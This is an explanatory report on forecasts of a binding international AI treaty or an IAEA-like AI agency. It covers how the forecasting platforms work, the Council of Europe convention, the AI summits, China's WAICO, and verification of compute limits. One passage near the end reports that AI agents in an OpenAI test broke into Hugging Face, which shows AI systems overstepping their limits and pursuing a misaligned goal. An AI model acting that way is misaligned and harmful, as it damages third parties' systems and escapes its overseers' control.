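# Forecasts of a binding international AI treaty or a global AI agency

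## What the questions ask and how to read the probabilities

Since 2023, users of online forecasting platforms have estimated the probability that governments will bind themselves to common rules for artificial intelligence. Their questions concern three outcomes: a binding treaty among many countries, an accord between the United States and China, and an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. The main platforms are Metaculus, which pools volunteers' estimates, and two prediction markets, Manifold and Polymarket, where users trade on the outcome.

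A foundation or ministry deciding whether to work for years on a draft treaty or put the same effort into national law needs some idea of how likely a treaty is and by when. Experts often give opinions on this, but seldom with a probability and a deadline, so nobody can check them afterwards. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* similarly argues that pundits are rarely held accountable for bold claims, while a scored forecast leaves a record. A low probability isn't by itself a reason to work on something else, since a 5% chance of a strong treaty may deserve more effort than a 60% chance of a weak declaration. Forecasts also show people who disagree how far apart they are.

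### How each platform arrives at a number

Metaculus collects a probability from each user and publishes a community prediction, which is the median of the users' forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. Because the median is the middle value, one person who enters 95% when everybody else is near 5% barely moves it. But the median also gives well-informed users no more weight than uninformed ones. *Metaculus and medians* reports a critic's objection that users cannot size their bets, so an expert with strong evidence has no way to outweigh a guess.

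When a question has few forecasters, the median can move a lot as people join or leave, even if nobody changes their forecast. Metaculus gives an example with three invented users. Alex enters 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%, and it falls to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it falls to 50%.

Withdrawals matter a lot for treaty questions because these stay open for years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. On a seven-year question, that is a little over eight months. Today's median may therefore include far fewer people than have ever answered. Metaculus announced changes to this feature in June 2025, so a shift in a long-running forecast around then may be due to old entries lapsing.

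Manifold is a play-money market. Users spend points on yes or no shares, and the price of a yes share, which pays one point if the event happens, serves as the probability. A formula sets the price from a pool of shares, and the larger the pool, the less a given trade moves the price. The simplest such formula keeps the product of the yes shares and the no shares in the pool constant. With 200 yes shares and 50 no shares, the price is 20%, and a single bet of 50 points on yes raises it to 50%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet raises it to about 23%. Other traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, but on a quiet question about a treaty in the 2030s, nobody may be watching. Manifold's users also write and resolve their own questions, sometimes loosely. The creator of *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* planned to resolve it to "my subjective credence" if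 no clear result appeared.

Polymarket traders bet real money, which gives them a stronger reason to be right, but yes prices can be too high for distant, unlikely events. Suppose a yes share costs 3 cents and a trader is sure the event will not happen. Buying a no share at 97 cents earns 3 cents after three years, or about 1% a year. Unless the platform pays interest on such holdings, few people will tie up money for that return, so the yes price can stay at a few cents even if hardly anyone thinks the event is that likely.

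### Treaties, signatures and the wording of a question

A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it resolves as yes or no. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract and gives them priority over the background material on the same page. For questions about AI agreements, most of the difficulty comes from a few legal terms.

A treaty creates obligations under international law, whether it is called a convention, agreement or protocol, but a declaration or joint statement does not, even if heads of government sign it. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the first AI summit in November 2023, is not binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is a binding treaty.

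A state normally joins a treaty in steps. It first signs the treaty, which endorses the text and creates only a light duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament has agreed, and so consents to be bound. The treaty enters into force when it takes legal effect, commonly once a set number of states have ratified it. A state that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force is a party to it. Years can pass between these steps, and a treaty may never enter into force. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, and the treaty had still not entered into force 25 years after the US signed it.

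The United States can join a binding international agreement through a treaty or an executive agreement. Under its constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. An executive agreement avoids that vote and is just as binding under international law. Some executive agreements rest on an act of Congress, which takes ordinary majorities, and others on the president's own powers. Barack Obama brought the country into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and his successor withdrew from it. If two forecasting questions are otherwise the same, the one that requires only a "binding agreement" should have a higher probability than the one that requires Senate ratification, because it also counts executive agreements, which are easier to make.

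Single words can decide how a question resolves, as in this invented example: "Will the United States and China sign, before January 1, 2031, a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI models?" Suppose that in June 2029 both governments sign a treaty that caps training runs but requires no reporting or inspections, and that the U.S. Senate has not voted on it by the deadline.

| Wording of the question | Answer |
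|---|---|
| sign a treaty that **limits** computing power | Yes |
| **be party to** a treaty that limits computing power | No, because the United States has not ratified |
| sign a treaty that **monitors** computing power | No, because the text has a cap and no monitoring |

The "monitor" requirement is not met here, although it sounds like the weaker demand and a forecaster might well give it the higher probability. If the two governments had agreed to report large training runs to each other without capping them, the first and third answers would swap.

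### Time decay

A forecast with a fixed deadline falls as time passes without the event, because less time remains in which it could happen. This is time decay. Its size follows from one assumption, that the event arrives at a constant rate of h per year. Cut each year into n short slices. The chance that nothing happens in one slice is 1 − h/n, and the chance that nothing happens in T years is that figure multiplied by itself nT times. As the slices shrink, the product approaches exp(−hT). The probability that the event happens within T years is what remains:

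P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

Suppose the forecast is 20% with five years to go. Then exp(−5h) = 0.8, so h is about 0.045. If there is no news, the formula gives about 16% with four years left, 13% with three, 9% with two, and 4% with one.

Suppose an AI summit took place during the first of those years. The forecast's fall from 20% to 16% over that year would not be evidence that the summit failed, because the same forecasters, with the same views, would have produced the same fall without a summit. It is fairer to compare the rates. If the forecast is still 20% after a year, h has risen by a quarter, to 0.056, and forecasters have grown more hopeful. If the forecast is 10%, h has fallen by about two fifths, and the passage of time alone does not explain the drop. The passage of time lowers this forecast by only about 0.3 points in the first month, so a drop of four points within the week of a summit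 also needs some other explanation. If the question has few forecasters, the explanation may be that one of them withdrew.

The constant rate is a simplification. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so if talks have not begun and too little time remains to complete them, the probability should drop faster than the formula gives. Forecasters may also expect pressure for a treaty to build late in the period, as AI grows more capable. In that case the probability can hold steady for years and then fall quickly.

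### How accurate forecasters have been

Forecasts have a good record on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus reports that its community prediction is well calibrated, meaning that events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. It also reports that the prediction finished in the 99.5th percentile of a large forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an older analysis, found a score of 0.127 across all questions, with worse scores where forecasts had moved more.

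In spring 2026 Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been 20 points behind. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points by summer 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance. These scores put the best bots level with strong human forecasters, but they don't measure how close either group comes to the truth. The questions were also short-term. All those in the spring set concerned events between January and May 2026, and a typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

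How far such results apply to diplomacy is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concerns a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the benchmark's examples, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the novel geopolitical problems with sparse data that its clients bring. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the objection fits treaty questions well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but treats its performance on other kinds as not yet measured.

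Forecasts about AI itself have been less accurate. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution found by AI agents to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes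 problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The big errors were more about how fast the technology would improve than about how fast society would react. The implication for treaty forecasts is unclear. People who expect very capable AI too late may also expect political demand for a treaty too late. But the economy's slow response is a reason to doubt that governments will act as fast as the models improve.

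None of this is a track record on treaties. A forecaster who gives 5% to an AI treaty by 2035 may not learn the outcome until 2035, whereas one who answers 99 questions about the spring learns all 99 outcomes by summer. Scores also barely distinguish good forecasts from poor ones when events are rare. If 5% of such events happen, a person who enters 5% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.05, better than Metaculus's average, without knowing which events will happen. If the true chance is 2%, that person's forecast is two and a half times too high, but their score is only 0.0009 worse per question on average. Distinguishing that difference from luck would take roughly 350 independent questions, and there are far fewer comparable treaties. It seems reasonable to take the gap between a 3% forecast and a 30% forecast seriously, and to make little of the gap between 3% and 6%.

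### The date of a stored forecast

Many past forecasts survive only in copies of question pages that web archives and search tools saved. The probability in a copy may be older than the copy itself, because the server may send an earlier version of the page or the page may load its forecast separately from its text. A copy saved in November can therefore show a probability from June or from the year before, and its date is only the latest possible date for that forecast. Two copies with the same probability may both show the same old forecast, so they don't prove that forecasters' views stayed the same.

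Careful publishers give the date of a forecast separately from the date they checked whether its question had resolved. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, uses Metaculus probabilities from an August 11 snapshot and says that it checked on August 19 which questions had resolved. A 20% forecast with five years to run falls by about four points in the first year simply because less time remains, so misdating it by a year produces an error of about that size.

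## Forecasts of a treaty among many countries, and the one that exists

Governments have already written one binding AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature on September 5, 2024. A forecaster who thinks an AI treaty among many countries is unlikely must therefore mean a treaty that has taken effect, or one that restricts AI more than this one does.

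### What the convention requires

Most of the duties in the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) concern the rights of people affected by AI systems. Each party must give these people enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or heavily influenced, and a way to complain to an authority. Each party must also seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights and democracy and, where appropriate, require testing before a system is first used.

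One clause comes closer to the limits that advocates of a strict treaty want. It requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on certain uses of AI. A government can comply by making this assessment without banning anything, and the clause covers only uses that the government itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

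The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which the text does not define. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) cites media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave the private sector out. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the obligations to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU declared that it would do so through its 2024 AI Act, so its ratification seems to add little to what companies there already had to do.

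The convention also has three exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defense. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a very large model in its own data center would normally fall under the research exemption, and a military AI program under the defense exemption.

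Enforcement is mostly national. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body and reports to a conference of all the parties within two years. The conference can make recommendations, but the treaty does not provide for international inspections or penalties. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

### Who has signed and ratified

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in a copy from October 23, 2026, lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on May 15, 2026.

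The convention must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. At least four more ratifications are necessary, and three of them must come from member states because the EU is not one. Even if all four had arrived the day after the October copy, the convention could not have taken effect before February 1, 2027, so it binds no country in late 2026.

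The threshold is not high. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, and their ratifications would satisfy the member-state requirement. A forecasting question could also resolve differently depending on whether it relied on the Council of Europe's website or on the legal definition of a party. The website already lists the EU under "Parties", although strictly nobody is a party to a treaty that is not in force.

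China took no part in drafting the treaty. According to the Council of Europe (2025), a country that didn't take part can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if it is invited and every party agrees.

### What the summits produced

Governments have also held four AI summits since 2023, but none produced a binding agreement. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Governments and several AI companies also set out a plan for testing new models.

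In Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, 43 forecasters estimated the probability that leading institutions at Bletchley would commit to specific, substantial safety measures. The question resolved No, so an announced plan was apparently not enough. A copy from June 2026 includes the result but not the detailed criteria or the last forecast, so it is impossible to tell whether the forecasters expected this outcome.

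In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration, and 27 countries and the EU backed a longer statement by ministers. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments.

The Paris summit in February 2025 put more weight on economic opportunity. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe convention at the summit.

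Britain declined to sign the statement, which had no legal force, five months after the same government had signed a binding convention. The United States also signed the convention and declined the statement, though its president changed in between. Governments evidently care about more than whether a text is binding. A treaty that exempts national security and lets them choose how to treat companies can be easier to sign than a declaration whose message they dislike.

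Kraus attributes much of the shift away from safety to the Trump administration, but also blames competition with China and industry lobbying. France began to oppose strict rules for general-purpose AI in 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office. If Kraus is right, a new American president would remove only part of the resistance to a strict treaty. Kraus was writing in August 2025. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, also ended without a binding agreement.

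### Three markets on Manifold

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* collects many separate predictions, including one that there will be "an international treaty/agreement centered on AI". After a trader asked whether a deal between any two states would count, the creator ruled in December 2025 that the agreement must be legally binding and signed by at least three countries. The creator gave the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as examples of what would count, while the Bletchley and Seoul declarations would not.

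A copy from April 2026 shows 225 traders for the whole collection, but it displays only twenty predictions, and the treaty is not among them. Those twenty appear to be in order of price, from 98.3% down to 67%, so the treaty's price was probably no higher than 67%, which is a very loose limit.

The Council of Europe convention could arguably satisfy this question, since Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania all signed it between January and June 2026, so three countries did sign a treaty on AI that year. But the text dates from 2024 and is not yet in force. The question most naturally means a new treaty, and its creator, who promises to settle ambiguities by "best judgement", would probably agree. Any price on this question still partly reflects traders' guesses about how the creator will read it.

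The Manifold question *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, which has a deadline at the end of 2030, concerns the proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The proposal came out of work by members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team. Their funding application on Manifund, a site that finances small projects, describes a treaty that would ban large training runs and dismantle large clusters of AI chips.

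The market resolves yes if one sovereign state, of any size, ratifies a treaty that provides for a joint AI safety laboratory, an international AI safety commission, and a ban on large training runs outside the laboratory's control. The treaty need not be in force. The Council of Europe convention has none of these features. It would also fail the ratification test, since its only ratification so far came from the EU, which is not a sovereign state. A September 2025 copy of the market includes these rules but not the price or the number of traders.

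Only the third market has a recorded price. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% with nine traders in a copy from March 2026. It resolves yes if, before January 1, 2034, governments halt the training of frontier AI systems above some threshold or impose strict limits meant to prevent artificial general intelligence. The policy must be binding or enforced, with mechanisms such as chip controls, inspections or sanctions.

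The market also requires either that the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom all adopt the moratorium, or that some of them adopt it and commit to enforcing it against the rest through diplomatic pressure and credible threats of escalation. Coordinated national policies would count, so the market could resolve yes without a treaty.

| Question | Would the Council of Europe convention satisfy it? |
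|---|---|
| Metaculus: concrete commitments at Bletchley | No, because the convention did not come out of the summit |
| Manifold: binding AI treaty with three or more signatories in 2026 | Probably not, although three countries signed the convention that year |
| Manifold: one state ratifies the proposed safety treaty by the end of 2030 | No, because the convention has none of the three required features |
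| Manifold: moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 | No, because the convention does not limit training |

### What nine traders and a subsidy do to a price

A subsidy on Manifold is extra play money in the pool that sets the price. It makes the price harder to move and increases what a trader can win by correcting a wrong price, but it doesn't push the price toward yes or no.

The safety-treaty market has "250M Subsidy" in its title. M is a common abbreviation for mana, Manifold's play money, so this presumably means 250 mana and not 250 million. That is a small pool, and if it held 250 shares on each side, a single bet of 250 mana on yes would raise the price from 50% to 80% under the constant-product formula.

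The moratorium market appears to have had a pool of about 10,000 points in March 2026 but only 3,300 points of trading. Under the same formula, moving a pool of that size from 50% to 23% would take a bet of about 8,300 points. Unless somebody added most of the subsidy later, the market must have opened well below 50%, and the 23% may reflect the creator's opening probability more than the traders' views. A large pool helps when many people trade, but with only nine traders it can keep the probability close to where it opened.

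Hope may also raise the market's probability. The only comment on the moratorium market in March 2026 was "I hope so...", and people betting play money risk no real money when they bet on what they want. Taken at face value, 23% over almost eight years corresponds to a little over 3% a year. That is low, but high for an event that would need either Washington and Beijing to agree or a coalition willing to threaten those who refuse.

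None of these four questions has forecasts recorded both before and after a summit or the opening of the convention, so they give no evidence on whether any of these events changed forecasters' minds. The earliest recorded price on the moratorium question dates from a month after the New Delhi summit.

### Whether the convention is a precedent for a stricter treaty

The best argument for higher probabilities is that governments negotiated this convention in about two years, which is fast for a treaty that 46 member states and eleven other countries helped to draft. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to May 2019, when the Council of Europe's ministers asked for a feasibility study. The negotiating committee held its first plenary session in spring 2022 and its tenth in March 2024, and the Council of Europe adopted the text that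 May.

The usual reply is that countries could agree on the convention because it restricts so little, and the drafting history supports this. The feasibility study gave three advantages of a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to each state: it would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature, it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to be bound by it. Stoyanova also finds that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, notably when the drafters decided to regulate companies only indirectly.

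The convention's obligations require consistency with human rights law, and its principles could in turn help that law develop, so Stoyanova does not conclude that the obligations are weak. This is a fair defense of the convention as a human rights treaty, but it gives little support to a forecast that governments will limit the training of AI models.

Strict treaties can also take effect quickly. The Montreal Protocol, which required countries to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals, opened for signature in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989. The AI convention has already been open for longer than that without taking effect. The protocol built on a loose framework convention from 1985, and the AI convention's preamble likewise allows for further instruments. But the chemicals had few producers and substitutes were within reach, whereas a government that gives up a leading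 AI model has no obvious substitute.

The Samotsvety members' application on Manifund lists the opposite effect as a risk of their own project, since pushing for an early treaty could produce a weak one that makes a strong one harder to get later. The convention is too new for anyone to know whether it will lead to a stronger treaty, as in the ozone example, or make one harder to get.

The convention took a little over four years to get from the first negotiating session to the first ratification. At that pace, talks on the proposed safety treaty would have had to begin by about the end of November 2026 to produce a ratification by the end of 2030. A serious accident could make governments move faster, and a small state can ratify quickly once a text exists. The moratorium market's deadline is three years later, and national policies that need no ratification would count. That is some reason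 to think a moratorium is more likely by its deadline than the safety treaty is by its own, even though a moratorium needs the major powers.

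## Forecasts of an international AI agency

In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They described an authority that could inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers deploy their systems. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea but noted that only member states could create such an agency. He announced an advisory body instead.

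### How the IAEA works and how long it took to create

The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors then visit the sites, measure the material, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell on the next visit whether any material is missing. If a government cheats, the agency's main recourse is to report it to the UN Security Council.

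These inspections mostly cover countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, which include the United States and China, accept some inspections of civilian sites but none of their weapons programs. An AI agency would need to focus its inspections on the United States and China, because the most advanced developers are there.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in a speech to the UN in December 1953. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the statute entered into force in July 1957, a little over three and a half years after the speech. It needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and Canada. The agency at first had few of the powers people now associate with it. Inspections of all the nuclear material in a country became standard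 only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. A forecasting question only about whether an AI agency exists could therefore resolve yes a decade before anyone inspects a data center.

### Three questions about an AI agency

Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative* (2023) has a deadline at the end of 2029. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The question opened on October 8, 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, but the earliest recorded forecast is from more than a year later. Copies from December 2024 and February 2025 both show 50% from 69 forecasters, with the middle half of the forecasts between 20% and 65%. Some of that spread may come from the wording, because forecasters may disagree about whether "like IAEA" requires inspectors or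 includes any international body that regulates AI.

Metaculus lists related questions beside each question, so later forecasts for the agency question appear on other questions' pages. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* listed the agency question at 47% from 87 forecasters, and another Metaculus page saved that month listed it at 42% from 86. A forecast of 50% in February 2025 would have fallen to about 40% by then just because less time remained. So forecasters don't seem to have become more pessimistic over this period, which included the New Delhi summit, and may have become slightly more optimistic. But the two June figures differ by five points with only one more forecaster, so a change of that size means little.

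Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be* requires at least three members of the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States, but does not mention any power to regulate. On September 3, 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) asked whether the forecast for that question would be above 52% eight days later. The answer was no, and the page shows the forecast at 46.4%.

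By October the median forecast had fallen to 40%. The page for Metaculus' *Will Extinction Rebellion, or a splinter group, be declared a terrorist organisation* (2019) lists that figure early in the month, and RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* (2023) has the same figure from mid-October. Time decay explains only about one point of the fall, and no AI summit took place in those weeks. In late September the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI, which may have led some forecasters to lower their estimates. But the number of forecasters also appears to have grown from 34 to 44, and ten newcomers alone could have moved the median that far.

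A copy of the forecast stored in June 2026 shows 49% from 90 forecasters, while one stored in July shows 35% from 86. The number of forecasters normally only grows, so the July copy probably shows an older forecast, and the probability may have risen rather than fallen. Neither figure has an exact date, so they can't be used to judge how forecasters reacted to New Delhi.

The third question, Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force by May 30*, resolves yes if a body modeled after the IAEA comes into legal force before May 31, 2027. Its creator set the deadline four years after a public letter about AI risk, partly because the IAEA was set up less than four years after Eisenhower's speech. The United States and China don't have to join. At least two major news sources must report that the body is in force, and after at least one state has ratified it, more than one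 must describe it as similar to the IAEA. It doesn't matter if other sources disagree.

The rules also mistakenly give May 31, 2023 as the last date for the news reports, which is before the June 2023 article that the market cites. Under a literal reading of the rules, the market could only resolve no. The creator presumably meant 2027, but traders have to rely on that assumption.

| Question | Deadline | Countries that must take part | Latest recorded forecasts |
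|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-like agency (Metaculus) | End of 2029 | None named in the title | 42% and 47%, June 2026 |
| New AI safety organization (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | Three G7 members | 49% and 35%, June and July 2026 copies |
| Watchdog in legal force (Manifold) | May 30, 2027 | None in particular | 64%, December 2025 |

### Why the earliest deadline has the highest forecast

The question that allows the least time has the highest probability, although more time should make an agency more likely. The Manifold question has looser criteria, since a few small states could satisfy it if journalists compared their organization to the IAEA. It also had only 20 traders.

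The price history of Manifold's market on an AI watchdog suggests that almost nobody was following it. The price was 66% with 19 traders in June 2025 and 64% with 20 traders in December. If the monthly chance of a watchdog being created had stayed constant, the price should have fallen to about 55% with less time left. Total trading appears to have grown only from 670 to 690 points over those six months, so the price stayed up because people had almost stopped trading, not because news had made a watchdog more likely. The price was also 66% in November 2024, so it shows no reaction to the Paris summit.

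Manifold also has a copy of the first Metaculus question, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations. Another Manifold page, *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency to oversee*, listed that copy at 73% in November 2024, while the Metaculus original was at 50% in December. Looser criteria can hardly explain a 23-point gap between two forecasts of the same event, so the high prices on this subject seem to be due to Manifold's traders, or the lack of them.

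On Manifold, the probability was higher for the later deadline, as expected, with 66% for a watchdog by May 2027 and 73% for an agency by the end of 2029. The looser criteria for a watchdog still seem to matter. If both events had a 66% chance by May 2027, the constant-rate formula would give about 89% by the end of 2029. The lower figure of 73% suggests that traders thought the agency in the Metaculus question was harder to create. The 64% figure is poor evidence that governments will probably set up an agency with inspectors by 2027.

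### Whether any existing body would count

The UN has created two AI bodies since these questions opened. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel in August 2025, and its 40 experts serve until February 2029 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

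Neither body can inspect a company or impose rules, so neither resembles the agency in the first question. States do not ratify them, so they do not qualify for the Manifold market. The panel comes closer to qualifying under the second question, because G7 countries belong to the UN and much of the panel's work concerns safety. But Metaculus still listed that question as open in June 2026, so it apparently did not count the panel.

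National AI safety institutes, which test AI models for governments, formed an international network in November 2024. Five G7 countries were among its founders. It began as a way for the institutes to work together and had no treaty or powers of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered it as a host for regular reports on the risks of advanced AI, but warned of "institutional uncertainties". The easiest way for the second question to resolve yes might be for the network's members to turn it into a permanent organization with its own staff. Metaculus would have to decide whether the result was new, since the network is older than the earliest recorded forecast on that question.

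China has gone further and founded an organization by treaty, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). China's legislature has since ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), which cites the foreign ministry.

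WAICO resembles the IAEA's work promoting nuclear technology more than its inspections. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an organization of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* also lists training and joint research for developing countries. There is demand for this. Mills cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives.

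WAICO would not satisfy the second question, because none of the 37 members that SESEC lists belongs to the G7. It probably would not satisfy the first either, because none of these functions involves overseeing transformative AI. It could satisfy the Manifold question, however. China's ratification means that newspaper comparisons with the IAEA now count, and WAICO needs only a few of them if its agreement is in force by the end of May 2027. Either condition could go unmet, and a body that trains engineers and sets standards gives newspapers little reason to compare it with the IAEA. A probability well below 64% seems reasonable, and most of it would come from WAICO, which has no power to conduct inspections.

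The founding agreement also affects the Manifold question about a binding AI agreement in 2026. It fits the question creator's rule better than the Council of Europe convention does, because it is new, far more than three countries signed it that year, and it creates an organization under international law. The creator could still reject it, since both treaties given as examples restrict what countries may do.

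Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative at its launch. Mills instead describes it as a rival bloc. If Mills is right, WAICO could make a single agency less likely, because China and its partners would already have their own organization to defend.

### Whether nuclear inspections are a good model

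The argument for an agency starts with the harm an AI system can do far from the country that regulates its developer. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the online platform Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. In Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. An international agency could set one safety standard for all developers, so that a country with strict rules would not lose business to one with lax rules.

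Each government could regulate its own companies and share what it learns about incidents, without a global agency or international inspectors. That would be quicker to arrange, but governments would have to trust each other's regulators, and a government that suspected a rival of cheating would have no neutral inspector to send.

The usual technical objection is that inspectors could not verify compliance. In Lenta.ru's Russian news report *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely and says that verifying a comprehensive ban is practically impossible. Developers keep their most advanced work secret, AI has huge numbers of users, and the same technology has civilian and military uses and can be part of many other systems. Verification is also harder than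 for nuclear weapons because a trained AI model is a file that can be copied, unlike the kilograms of hard-to-produce uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.

This objection is stronger against a ban on AI than against oversight of the largest training runs. Training a leading model takes many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, usually in large data centers, and inspectors can look for these. OpenAI's leaders suggested tracking computing power and energy use for this reason. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a threshold of computing power above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and management. The network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Security audits would also help with the copying problem by making models harder to steal.

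Inspectors would have to lower the threshold and visit more sites as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. They would also have little control over a model once its developer had released it for anyone to download. It seems technically feasible to inspect the largest training runs for some years, but not every use of AI.

Politics seems the bigger obstacle. Metaculus lists four "key factors" for its question on a new safety organization, and three concern American opposition. It labels one of these, "US opposes international AI oversight", as making the organization more likely, which must be an error. The fourth is that AI disasters could force governments to cooperate. The Hugging Face incident was a small test of that idea. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that AI looked set to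 dominate the UN's meetings of world leaders that September. But in the same month, technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

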